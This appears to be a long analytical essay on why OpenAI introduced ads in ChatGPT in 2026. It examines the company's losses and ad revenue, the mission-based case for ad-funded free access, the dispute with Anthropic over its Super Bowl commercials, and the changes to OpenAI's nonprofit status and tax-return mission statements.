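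Confusing the two makes OpenAI's finances look much better than they were. With $20 billion of revenue and the same costs, it would have lost $14 billion, not $21 billion. The estimate of just over $9 billion for OpenAI's 2025 computing costs was probably also too low, since the accounts show $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft, apparently mostly for computing.

### Could OpenAI have paid its costs without ads?

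OpenAI's customers were not covering its costs when it announced the ads. In 2025 the company spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in. Altman has also described spending commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, which would average $175 billion a year, more than 13 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites a narrower projection from The Information that put OpenAI's capital spending at $115 billion by 2029. Either figure made Altman's 2024 forecast that OpenAI could pay for its computing without ads look doubtful, at least for the amount of computing it now wanted.

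OpenAI was paying the difference with investors' money, and in early 2026 it could easily raise more. Zitron reports that it ended 2025 with just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it in cash. That was enough to cover another operating loss as large as the last one. In March, less than two months after the ad test began, OpenAI announced that investors had committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion.

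The Information forecast that OpenAI would use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to Radar Digital. The money committed in the March round alone would cover both years, though OpenAI may not have had it all at once, because investors can attach conditions or pay in stages. Still, OpenAI could raise that much, so it did not need advertisers to keep it running in January.

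OpenAI's position has since become harder. It lost about $13.5 billion on operations in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of paying staff in shares, according to Radar Digital's summary of a Financial Times report. The company wanted to raise $30 billion in September but cut its target to $20 billion, and by early November it had received about $11 billion.

Revenue has also stopped growing, at least for now. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below OpenAI's goal. OpenAI calculates this figure by adding projected customer spending on usage to income from active subscriptions. The company expects revenue of about $35 billion for 2026.

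OpenAI might therefore have a stronger case for needing ads in December 2026 than when it introduced them. The later trouble cannot explain the January decision, though executives may have expected it.

### What became of the options Altman preferred

Altman ranked subscriptions first, and OpenAI had sold them for almost three years before it announced ads. They brought in a great deal of money, but not nearly enough to cover the company's costs. To make up its 2025 operating loss, OpenAI would have needed about 87 million more Plus subscribers at $240 a year each, even if they had cost nothing to serve. That would have meant raising the paying share of its billion weekly users from about 5% to about 14%. *OpenAI 决定靠卖广告养 AI* (roughly, "OpenAI decides to fund AI by selling ads"), an article from the Chinese technology site TMTPost, argues that no realistic share of paying users would be enough.

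Subscription revenue depends on the price as well as the share of users who pay. OpenAI tried a cheaper subscription first, selling Go in other countries for up to five months before it brought ads to the United States. It did not try this with Americans, so it never found out how many of them would have paid $8 for a version certain to stay ad-free.

Altman had also hoped to charge a lot for AI that does a skilled worker's job, such as an automated software engineer. In July 2026, six months after it announced ads, OpenAI combined its agents and coding tools in one paid app, ChatGPT Work. In a blog post that month, *Again, What About the AI Ads?*, John Battelle (2026) called the work part of the app "quite good overall" and cheaper than Claude. OpenAI may still earn a lot from an agent that undercuts a competitor, but it could not charge whatever it liked for one.

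OpenAI's sales to businesses were growing quickly when it added ads, and they kept growing afterwards. It told the Financial Times that its annualised enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter of 2026. But it was also falling behind Anthropic, which had 41% of business AI subscriptions in the second quarter, more than OpenAI, according to data cited by TMTPost from Ramp, a company that handles business spending.

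Anthropic's accounts suggest that an AI company can keep its losses far below OpenAI's by selling to businesses. In the prospectus for its own listing, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, about one twenty-fourth of OpenAI's. Anthropic does not have to serve ChatGPT's billion weekly users, so OpenAI could not have copied its approach and kept the free version of ChatGPT as it was. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that selling AI to businesses had failed as a way to pay for frontier research.

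OpenAI gave commissions the shortest trial before turning to ads. It announced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, with sellers paying a fee on each purchase, and announced ads less than four months later. In December Altman had postponed work on both ads and shopping agents, but only the ads were ready to announce by mid-January. When OpenAI listed the main parts of its business at the end of August 2026, it did not mention commissions, even though Altman had preferred them to ads. The checkout was evidently not bringing in enough to count as one of the company's main sources of income, though the omission doesn't prove that it had failed.

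OpenAI therefore does badly on the test of order if the alternatives had to fail first. Subscriptions and business sales were growing, it had barely tried commissions, and its main app for paid agents came later. It does better on a looser test, because years of selling subscriptions and business products had not closed the gap between its income and spending. Altman never said how long he would give the other options.

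### How much the ads have earned

OpenAI has mostly reported its ad income as an annualized run rate. A spokesman gave the first figure, more than $100 million for the US pilot, in late March, when the company had just over 600 advertisers, according to Newswav's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, gave the newest figure, $3 billion, at an industry event in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

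| Date in 2026 | Annualised run rate | Equivalent per month |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | $8 million |
| 31 August | $1 billion | $83 million |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | $167 million |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | $250 million |

The growth is very fast, but the last figure is a run rate that projects a full year of revenue from the period around Cyber Monday, when shops spend heavily on ads. EconoTimes noted that it is too early to tell whether the business will hold that pace. The $2 billion figure is probably a better guide to an ordinary month.

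Whether OpenAI meets its 2026 ad target depends on whether the target was for revenue earned during the year or for a run rate. The Daily Upside reported that in April the company expected "to make $2.5 billion from ads this year". If that meant revenue earned in 2026, OpenAI will almost certainly fall short. Even if it had earned at the next run rate in the table every month, and December brought in $250 million, the total would be only about $1.2 billion. The real figure is likely to be below $1 billion. If the target was a run rate of $2.5 billion by December, OpenAI has already passed it. SiliconANGLE described it as a target "by the end of the year", which could mean either.

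MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that, only days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion milestone, several advertising agencies had written on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results. Their complaints matter because agencies have to justify how they spend their clients' money, but a few LinkedIn posts are not enough to establish how common the problem was.

In its announcement, OpenAI gave the example of an online shop whose sales came to three times what it spent on ChatGPT ads over 28 days. Even so, a shop that spends $100 on ads and sells $300 of goods loses money if the goods cost it more than $200. It is also a single example that OpenAI chose. The number of advertisers has risen sharply since then, so plenty of businesses think the ads are worth trying, but many have had little time to decide whether to keep buying them.

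### About a dollar per user

A billion dollars a year sounds like a lot of money until it is divided among ChatGPT's users. In August OpenAI had more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week, so a $1 billion run rate came to about $1 per person per year:

$1 billion ÷ 1 billion users = $1 a year

A Go subscriber pays $8 a month, or $96 a year, while OpenAI earned an average of $1 per user from ads. That average understates what it earned from each person who saw ads, because the billion users included subscribers on ad-free plans and people in countries where ads had not started. If only one user in ten saw ads, the average for those who did would be $10, still far below the price of Go.

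The ads were also small beside the company's losses:

$1 billion ÷ $20.92 billion = 4.8%

Even if the ads had cost nothing to sell or display, they would have covered only about 5% of the 2025 operating loss. At the March run rate, the share was about 0.5%. Ads would still cover only a small share in December, because the losses have grown as well. Four quarters like the third quarter of 2026 would produce an operating loss of $54 billion, and a full year of ads at the Cyber Monday rate would cover less than 6% of it.

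OpenAI therefore can't have been relying on ads to rescue it in 2026. The $2.5 billion it was targeting in ad revenue would have been far too little, even if it had earned all of it. To cover the 2025 loss, ads alone would have had to bring in about $21 billion a year, or $21 for each of a billion users.

### The bet on 2030

The sums change if OpenAI expected the ads to pay off years later. Battelle writes that the company has promised $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030. From a $3 billion run rate, it would have to multiply its ad revenue by about 2.4 every year for four years. The $100 billion would come to about $83 a year for each of today's 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly as much as a Go subscription, though the amount needed from each would fall if ChatGPT gained users.

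OpenAI seems to have raised its expectations a great deal. The income it aims to make from ads alone in 2030 is about four times what it had forecast for all income from free users in 2029.

Google earns well over $100 billion a year from ads, so a market of this size exists, but most advertisers already spend their money with Google, Meta or Amazon. In *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026) concluded that OpenAI's progress was not "the same movie" as those companies' early years, though OpenAI plainly hoped to repeat their growth.

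In July, Battelle raised a more specific doubt, that OpenAI might be shrinking the space it planned to sell to advertisers. The ads depend on people chatting, but the Financial Times had quoted OpenAI executives as saying that "chat is dead" as ChatGPT's main interface, and the company was moving towards a paid app for office workers. Battelle thought that the mobile version might remain a place for ads, but that marketers would wait until the company's plans were clearer. The growth since July suggests that many did not wait. It is harder to tell whether people will still want to chat with ChatGPT in 2030, when an agent might do their shopping for them.

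An advertising business takes years to build, so a company that waits until it is nearly out of cash will have started too late. OpenAI could have begun selling ads in 2026 because it was afraid of its costs in 2029, which is probably the best way to reconcile the small income from ads with a real worry about money. But starting early, while other income is still growing, is close to the opposite of using ads as a last resort.

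### Financial pressure or an ordinary step

People who think financial pressure drove the decision can point to the $21 billion operating loss and the commitments on top of it. TMTPost makes this case well, arguing that computing costs hit OpenAI harder than other AI companies because it has so many free users, and that ads were a source of income it could expand quickly. When the Wall Street Journal asked about the flat revenue in December, a spokesman replied that "our advertising business is scaling rapidly". This suggests that OpenAI now depends on ads for part of its appeal to investors, even if it does not yet need them to pay its bills.

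The timing fits this explanation less well. TMTPost sees signs of haste in June 2026, when, within a few weeks, OpenAI filed for its listing, its losses leaked and it expanded its ads. But OpenAI had announced the ads five months earlier, and Altman had been willing to postpone them in December 2025. A company desperate for income would have been more likely to take people off other projects to finish the ads.

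Ads may instead have been an ordinary step for a product whose users mostly don't pay. Fortune wrote in January that many people in technology had long expected them. Google, Meta and Amazon are profitable and run large advertising businesses, so companies that aren't in financial trouble also want ad revenue. OpenAI had begun hiring advertising specialists by December 2024, before its 2025 losses. If so, it would probably have added ads even without losses.

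Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google insisted that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, Fortune reported. Google has no objection to advertising, and Gemini also has a free version, but Google could afford to wait because its other businesses make enough money to support the app. OpenAI had no profitable business to pay for ChatGPT. Money therefore probably affected when OpenAI introduced ads, even if a company with ChatGPT's audience was likely to introduce them eventually.

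## The claim that ads serve the mission by paying for free use

OpenAI could have had a good reason to run ads even if it did not need them to stay in business. In January 2026 its executives argued that ads would let more people use ChatGPT, and that reaching more people was part of the company's purpose. Their statements add up to this argument:

1. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, including people who will never buy a subscription.
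2. Most people can't or won't pay for ChatGPT.
3. Somebody has to pay for the computing that free users need.
4. Ads can raise the money without spoiling what those users get.
5. Ads therefore serve the mission.

Fidji Simo wrote in the 16 January announcement that OpenAI's pursuit of advertising "is always in support of that mission and making AI more ...". She added that who gets access to capable AI will shape whether it "expands opportunity or reinforces the same divides".

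Altman wrote on X the same day that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay", and that he was hopeful "a business model like this can work". He also repeated the promises about answers and privacy and said he liked Instagram's ads. Carrigan (2026), in *The enshittification of ChatGPT begins!*, reproduced the post and asked how long the safeguards would last.

Five days later Sarah Friar defended the ads at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She said OpenAI's mission was AGI for the benefit of humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can ...". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) reports that she thought the company needed a strong business to bring AI to the wider population. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, said more bluntly that the company had to "pay for compute if you're going to give people access", according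 to Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*.

Alex Heath, who writes Sources, called this democratic framing "a nice bit of spin" on a financially motivated decision. He was probably right that OpenAI wanted the money, and Simo's "always" is hard to believe, since OpenAI also said it wanted more varied income. But the argument doesn't depend on pure motives, because a company can run ads to make money and still use some of it to improve its free service.

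### An investor's version

Bryan Kim of the venture-capital firm a16z made a fuller case on 9 February, the day the US test began. In *Of course they’re putting ads in AI*, Kim (2026) estimated that 5–10% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users paid for it. That would be 40 to 80 million people, a very large number for a subscription, but it would leave at least 720 million who paid nothing.

Kim thought most of them had little reason to pay. A programmer may get enough work out of an AI model that $200 a month seems cheap. But someone who asks why the sky is blue can find a good enough answer on Google for free, and help with emails rarely saves people enough work to justify a subscription. He concluded that every leading AI company would eventually need some form of advertising if it wanted billions of users.

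He was less convincing when he described much of the opposition to ads as "luxury beliefs", meaning positions people take for appearances. That does not answer Altman's own complaint from 2024 that ads set a company's incentives against those of its users, which would be a problem whatever the critics' motives.

Kim does not say in the post whether a16z owns shares in OpenAI. The post ends by inviting founders building advertising technology for AI to get in touch, so the firm evidently hopes to profit from such ads.

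### People who can't pay and people who won't

On 16 January Altman wrote about people who don't want to pay, but by 4 February he was writing about "billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions". The mission is a stronger reason to help people who can't pay than people who don't want to. A well-off person who would rather not spend $8 a month still has access to AI, while the same price could shut out a student in a poor country. Yet Kim attributes people's decision not to subscribe mostly to what they think ChatGPT is worth to them, and much less to what they can afford.

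Advertisers also prefer people with money, and someone who can't afford the Go plan is unlikely to book an advertised hotel. Ads therefore probably earn the most from free users who could have paid for a subscription, and OpenAI can use that income to serve those who couldn't. This would still be a subsidy from richer people to poorer ones. OpenAI introduced ads in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand months before India, which is consistent with such a subsidy, but a company that only wanted revenue would have chosen the same order.

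So far the subsidy is small. PPC Land reports that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025. Even at that volume, which is probably well below today's, the latest run rate for ads would come to a third of a cent per message:

$3 billion ÷ (2.5 billion × 365) ≈ $0.0033

Outsiders can't tell how much of a free reply's cost is covered by ad income. That income also goes into the same budget as everything else OpenAI earns, and the company can spend it on training new models as easily as on free messages.

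### The subscribers who were supposed to pay

At Harvard, Altman had wanted richer people's subscriptions to pay for everyone else's free use. He also seemed proud that the free version had no ads. In another interview that month, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he described OpenAI's mission as building AGI and distributing its benefits broadly. He then mentioned how many people used ChatGPT for free and said "we don't run ads" on it.

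Subscribers may already have been covering the cost of free use in 2025. About 70% of OpenAI's revenue came from the roughly 5% of users who paid, according to a Financial Times source cited by Tom's Guide. If that share held throughout 2025, those users paid OpenAI about $9.1 billion, more than the $7.5 billion it recorded as the direct cost of supplying its products. Subscribers may not have covered free use, though, if OpenAI counted much of its cost elsewhere in its accounts. Their payments weren't enough to fund research as well.

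Subscriptions would also have become a less attractive way to pay for free use as ChatGPT grew. Each new free user adds to OpenAI's costs but brings in nothing unless they later subscribe, so the company has a reason to keep free limits tight. OpenAI couldn't easily cover those costs by charging subscribers more, because they could move to Claude or Google's Gemini. With ads, a free user who asks more questions also brings in more money.

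OpenAI kept using subscriptions to subsidize free use after it added ads. Subscribers still provide most of the money, but free users now contribute too, by looking at ads. Tubefilter noted the irony that the "rich people" in Altman's plan still see no ads.

### What people get in return

Access to ChatGPT may do less for the mission if people only get a weaker version. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Go launched in the United States with GPT-5.2 Instant, a lightweight model, while more expensive plans offered more advanced ones. Go also lacked OpenAI's video generator and its programming agent, Codex. Simo had warned that AI could reinforce existing divides, and a cheap plan without the best tools for professional work leaves some of that divide in place.

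Kim would answer that most people don't need those tools, since nobody needs the best reasoning model to write an email or find a recipe. That is a fair point about what people do with ChatGPT now, but it is less persuasive about what they might do with a better model, because someone who has never had a programming agent can't easily tell whether it would be useful. Still, ads can widen access even if they don't make it equal. Go offered ten times as many messages as the Free plan, a real gain for someone who kept running out.

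Neowin quotes OpenAI's launch post as promising "higher quality free and low-cost options" in return for the ads. Free users who turn ads off do get fewer messages. TechRadar's reviewer, who tried the ad-free option for *ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free*, was not sure it was worth the trade-off. But the difference in limits doesn't establish that ads improved the free plan, because OpenAI could have either raised the limits for people who accept ads or lowered them for people who refuse. Comparing today's limits with those from before February 2026 would help show which it did.

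The Go plan fits the argument less well because its subscribers already pay. OpenAI can reply that the mission principle covers "making AI more accessible", and a low price does that. Kim cites Netflix's $8 plan as an example of ads adding to what a company earns from its lower-paying subscribers, and ads on Go could do the same. But OpenAI first sold Go in India without ads, for even less, which weakens the case that the low price depends on them. It may have lost money on those subscriptions, though, and could need ads to keep offering the plan.

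### Other ways to fund free use

Zoë Hitzig, the researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the ads, wrote that the company faced "a false choice" between ads and shutting people out. In her essay, which DT Next reprinted, she proposed three alternatives.

Hitzig's first proposal was a surcharge on businesses. A property website that uses AI to write listings or valuation reports, work its staff used to do, would pay extra to fund free or cheap access for the public. She modeled this on American telephone policy, under which the Federal Communications Commission makes telecom companies pay into a fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas and for poorer households. Her proposal is close to Altman's Harvard plan, except that businesses would pay instead of rich individuals.

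OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google for those businesses, so if it alone added a surcharge, some would take their work to a competitor. The telephone fund works because every carrier has to contribute, so an AI version would probably need a law or an industry-wide agreement. OpenAI could not have created either by itself in January 2026, though it could have argued for one.

Hitzig's other two proposals would do more to restrict the use of people's data than to raise money. One would allow ads but give a board of outside experts and users' representatives binding authority over how OpenAI uses conversations for ad targeting. The other would place users' data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to its members. Her example is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health records. Both proposals address whether ads can fund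 free use without spoiling it. OpenAI currently asks people to accept that they can, based on its own principles.

Hitzig accepted much of OpenAI's argument. She wrote that ad revenue could help keep the most powerful tools from going only to people who can pay, and noted that the top plans for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month. She objected to relying on ads without an outside check on the company that sells them.

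*Limiting Advertising on AI Platforms Would Be a Mistake*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that there is "no free lunch" and that without ads, paywalls will become higher and more expensive. It also points out that Google and Meta already spend advertising revenue on AI, so even a chatbot without ads can depend on advertising. But the paper argues against legal restrictions. One can agree that ads in chatbots should be legal and still think that OpenAI had a better way to pay for free use.

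### Who puts up with the ads

People can pay to avoid the ads, so those who can't afford Plus are more likely to see them. The independent audit published in August found that, within the group that sees ads, accounts representing poorer Americans received more of them, though it could not explain why.

OpenAI's best reply is that seeing an ad burdens a poor person less than paying for a subscription would. Someone with no money to spare would presumably rather scroll past a hotel ad than lose access to ChatGPT, and people have accepted the same trade from commercial television for decades. R Street adds that ads move the cost from consumers to the businesses that want to reach them. Consumers probably still pay some of it, because businesses have to recover what they spend on ads, and anyone persuaded by an ad to buy something they didn't need pays it in full.

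The bargain is therefore fair to poorer users only if the ads do them little harm. An unwanted ad for hot sauce is a minor annoyance compared with the benefit of using a capable chatbot for free. But an ad that leads someone short of money to take out an expensive loan could cost them far more than a year of Plus. OpenAI now accepts some ads for personal loans, so the fairness of the bargain depends heavily on how well it enforces its rules about people in financial hardship.

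### Anthropic's commercials

The access argument became central to a public quarrel between OpenAI and its competitors that began at Davos. On 20 January Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told Heath it was interesting that OpenAI had turned to ads "so early", and added that "maybe they feel they need to make more revenue". The next day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company did not need to "monetize a billion free users" because of a "death race" with another large company. Lehane called Amodei's comments "elitist" and "undemocratic". He answered Hassabis by offering to discuss ads any day with "the biggest online advertising platform in the world".

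On 4 February Anthropic released four commercials under the title "A Time and a Place", two of them for the Super Bowl four days later. Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) describes them as mocking the idea of ads in chatbot conversations. In one, a young man asks a muscular trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer answers like a chatbot, asks for personal details to tailor a workout plan, and then recommends a brand of insoles with a discount code. Another is set in a therapy session. Fortune (2026) quotes the data consultant Jess Ramos, who thought it "obliterated ChatGPT" by making fun of how many people use the chatbot for therapy. The trainer commercial never mentions ChatGPT, but OpenAI had announced its ads less than three weeks earlier.

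Anthropic gave its reasons the same day in *Claude is a space to think*, which accepts that ads have good uses, including paying for free services, but argues that they don't belong in conversations with Claude. Anthropic's analysis of users' conversations had found that an appreciable share were about sensitive or deeply personal matters, which people might otherwise take to a trusted adviser.

Anthropic illustrated the problem with a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would consider stress, habits and the bedroom, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. The company added that researchers don't yet understand well how the goals they set for a model affect its behaviour, so rewarding it for ad income could have unexpected effects.

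Anthropic also objected to ads that stay separate from the answers, as OpenAI's do. It argued that such ads would give a company a reason to keep people chatting, even when the most useful conversation might be a short one. It also expected a company to loosen its limits on ads once it had built ad revenue into its targets. These objections to OpenAI's plan are more serious than any in the commercials.

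### Altman's reply

Altman responded on X the day the commercials came out. He said they were funny and he had laughed, but he called them "clearly dishonest", saying that OpenAI's most important principle ruled out exactly what they showed. Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) gives the full text. The next day, he told the technology talk show TBPN that people would rightly stop using ChatGPT if it behaved as the commercials showed.

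Altman then wrote that "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people." He said OpenAI was glad to do that too, but felt strongly that it also had to reach people who couldn't pay. He claimed that more people in Texas used ChatGPT for free than used Claude in the whole United States, which gave OpenAI "a differently-shaped problem".

Altman's longest complaint in the post was that Anthropic wanted to control what people do with AI. He said it blocked some companies, including OpenAI, from its coding product and now wanted to tell others how to make money, and he called it an "authoritarian company". Kate Rouch, OpenAI's marketing chief, made the same argument: "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." Neither accusation bears on whether ads in a chatbot are good for its users.

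Altman was right that Anthropic's commercials misrepresented OpenAI's plan. They showed advertising inside the chatbot's advice, whereas OpenAI had promised to put a labelled ad below it. But OpenAI had apparently considered something like what the commercials showed. According to PPC Land, The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI employees were considering ways to give sponsored information preferential treatment in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI then ruled this out in its January principles.

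His remark about rich people was less accurate. *Sam Altman got exceptionally testy over Claude Super Bowl ads* pointed out that Claude also had a free plan. Claude's paid plans cost $17, $100 and $200 a month, while ChatGPT's cost $8 (Go), $20 (Plus) and $200. Claude's cheapest paid plan was therefore slightly cheaper than Plus, and only Go, which had ads, cost far less than any plan Anthropic sold.

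Altman's point about scale was stronger. Anthropic could afford a free plan without ads partly because relatively few people used it, so its example doesn't show that a company could afford one for a billion people. Anthropic said it was also widening access in other ways, such as training for teachers in more than 60 countries and discounts for nonprofits, but these reach far fewer people than ChatGPT does.

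Each company defended the position that suited its business, so neither had to give up much income for its principles, though that doesn't make either argument wrong. More than 90% of ChatGPT's users were on the Free and Go plans, according to Neowin, so ads let OpenAI earn something from nearly all of them. Anthropic earned its money from business contracts and subscriptions. Forgoing ads cost it little, as R Street observed, and gave people a reason to choose Claude over ChatGPT.

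Anthropic acknowledged that its choice had drawbacks and that other AI companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions". It wrote that Claude "will remain ad-free", which is firmer than anything Altman said in 2024. But it promised to be open about its reasons "should we need to revisit this approach", so it too left room for ads later.

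## The nonprofit origins, the mission statements and the commentators

OpenAI defended its ads by pointing to its mission, but it had recently changed how it described that mission to the US tax authorities. In eight successive returns it had said that its work was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman signed the first return without those words on 17 November 2025, two months before OpenAI announced the ads. OpenAI had already sold subscriptions and access to its models for years under the old wording, so the two events are less closely connected than they seem, though both could be read as steps in a change from a charity to an ordinary technology company.

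### From a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company that would try to advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) quotes their explanation that research "free from financial obligations" could focus better on benefiting people. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) lists Altman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Peter Thiel among the backers.

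Altman's later complaint about ads resembles the founders' reasoning. The founders wanted to do research without owing anyone a profit, and at Harvard Altman worried about what advertisers would want from ChatGPT. Both concerns are about how the people who provide the money affect the work, and neither implies that OpenAI should never charge for anything.

OpenAI went further in 2016, when it applied for tax-exempt status. It told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", would make its research freely available and had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organisations, according to the Associated Press's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Its statement about commercial products is the hardest of its early statements to reconcile with selling ads, but it is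 just as hard to reconcile with ChatGPT Plus, which OpenAI was selling almost three years before it announced the ads.

Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that a charity may change its plans if it reports the changes in its annual returns, which OpenAI had done. Liz Bourgeois, a company spokesperson, said OpenAI had changed how it pursued its mission but not the mission itself.

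In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and said its "primary fiduciary duty", meaning its main duty of loyalty, was to humanity. It also said it expected to need "substantial resources".

A year later OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money. It said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance. It therefore set up a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit, in which investors could earn a return up to a limit. Microsoft put in $1 billion at first and could receive up to 100 times that amount, according to *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, an article by a professor of management at Tufts University.

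By late 2024 investors wanted the limits removed. They provided $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. OpenAI spent months on a restructuring plan that would have freed the business from the nonprofit's control, then dropped that part in May 2025 (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). The same month, it wrote to California's attorney general to oppose a petition from civic and nonprofit leaders, arguing that their positions echoed those of competitors "who stand to gain from its downfall" (OpenAI, 2025).

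OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. It must report on the public benefit it provides, but Ebrahim points out that its board decides how to weigh these interests and what to report.

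The Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI Group. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued that stake at roughly $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). Donors gave the nonprofit about $130.5 million from 2016 to 2019, according to the accounts in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, so the stake was worth about a thousand times their gifts.

Ebrahim reports that the Foundation's board appoints every director of OpenAI Group, so he confuses ownership with control when he concludes that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. If those directors had thought ads were bad for the mission, the Foundation's reduced stake would not have stopped them from rejecting ads.

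### The mission in nine tax returns

The IRS's annual Form 990 asks US charities to describe their mission briefly. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's answers for 2016 to 2024. He notes that they carry legal weight because the IRS can use them to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption.

| Return for | Change in the wording | Free of a need for financial return? | Words about safety |
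|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | First version, which includes a wish to share plans and capabilities openly | Yes | "safe AI technology" |
| 2018 and 2019 | OpenAI drops the sentence about openness and working in a larger community | Yes | "safe AI technology" |
| 2020 | "Benefit humanity as a whole" becomes "benefit humanity" | Yes | "safe AI technology" |
| 2021 | OpenAI now plans to build general-purpose AI itself | Yes | "safe AI technology" |
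| 2022 and 2023 | AI should now "safely" benefit humanity | Yes | "safely" and "safe AI technology" |
| 2024 | A single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity | No | None |

OpenAI filed each tax return many months after the end of the year it covers. Altman signed the 2023 return on 13 November 2024, more than six months after he spoke at Harvard. The clause about financial return was therefore still part of OpenAI's stated mission when he called ads a last resort, and when Sarah Friar discussed ads with the Financial Times that December.

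The word "safely" was in only two of OpenAI's earlier tax returns. It first appears in the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022. The 2021 return, which Intellispect's *Openai Inc* reproduces, says that AI should benefit humanity but does not include "safely". News reports disagree about the word's history. Gioino (2026), in Fortune's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that it was in every earlier return, although her own list of the wordings confirms that it was in two.

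Gioino's headline also overstates the number of changes by one, since OpenAI has used six wordings and so made five changes. Her 2018 version seems to keep the sentence about openness, but a copy of the 2018 return in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* does not contain it.

The correction makes the 2024 change slightly less dramatic, but not trivial. OpenAI had said since its first return that it wanted AI technology to be safe, and its founders had written in 2015 that they wanted AI spread as widely "as is possible safely". The 2024 mission statement doesn't mention safety, though elsewhere in the same return OpenAI still describes the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity".

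### What the missing clause allowed

An organisation that has no need to generate a financial return doesn't have to make money for investors, but it can still charge its customers. Nonprofit hospitals bill patients, for example, and nonprofit universities charge tuition. The IRS plainly expects some charities to sell things, since Form 990 has separate lines for income from a charity's main work and from unrelated business.

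ProPublica's figures show that OpenAI's nonprofit earned nothing from sales through its charitable programmes in any year from 2016 to 2024. In 2024 its total revenue was $691,271, nearly all of it from investments, while the businesses it controlled took in $3.7 billion. OpenAI could therefore argue that the clause described only the charity, and that ads belong to a different company.

OpenAI's own returns weaken that argument. In them, OpenAI counted the for-profit companies' work among the charity's achievements and described those companies as legally bound to pursue its mission. The return for 2023 lists ChatGPT's free version as one of the year's accomplishments. If free access to ChatGPT counts towards the charity's mission, then how OpenAI pays for that access matters to the mission too.

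In its 2022 return, OpenAI used a stronger phrase, which the commentators seem to have missed. It wrote that its related companies must follow principles of safety and broad benefit in their research and deployment, "unencumbered by profit incentives". This applies to the companies that run ChatGPT, and advertising is a profit incentive, though subscriptions are too. The matching sentence in the 2023 return omits the phrase, so OpenAI had stopped using it there by November 2024.

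OpenAI kept the clause about financial return in five tax filings after it created an arm that promised investors profits. During those years it began charging developers for access to its models and selling ChatGPT subscriptions. The clause did not prevent either, so it probably would not have prevented ads, and removing it gave OpenAI no new permission.

The removal is better evidence of how OpenAI had come to see itself. By November 2025 it had outside shareholders with no limit on their profits, so it could hardly claim to be free of any need to earn a financial return. The old wording, doubtful since 2019, was now plainly wrong. Willison joked that OpenAI could finally start focusing on making money. Its lawyers may have been updating the tax filing to match a restructuring that had closed three weeks earlier, though OpenAI does not seem to have explained the timing.

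OpenAI also dropped its aim of making AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", which may matter more for the ads. Ads can spread the benefits more widely by paying for more people to use ChatGPT, but it would have been hard to call the benefits evenly distributed when people who pay $20 a month get better models and no ads. Under the shorter statement, OpenAI has to show that everyone benefits, but not that they benefit equally.

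### An older sentence than it looks

OpenAI's Charter had used nearly the same words as the short mission statement in 2018, so OpenAI did not write the statement to suit its ads. The words were also in its articles of incorporation, the legal document that sets out its purpose, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the restructuring. For years OpenAI had a short statement in those documents and a longer one in its tax returns.

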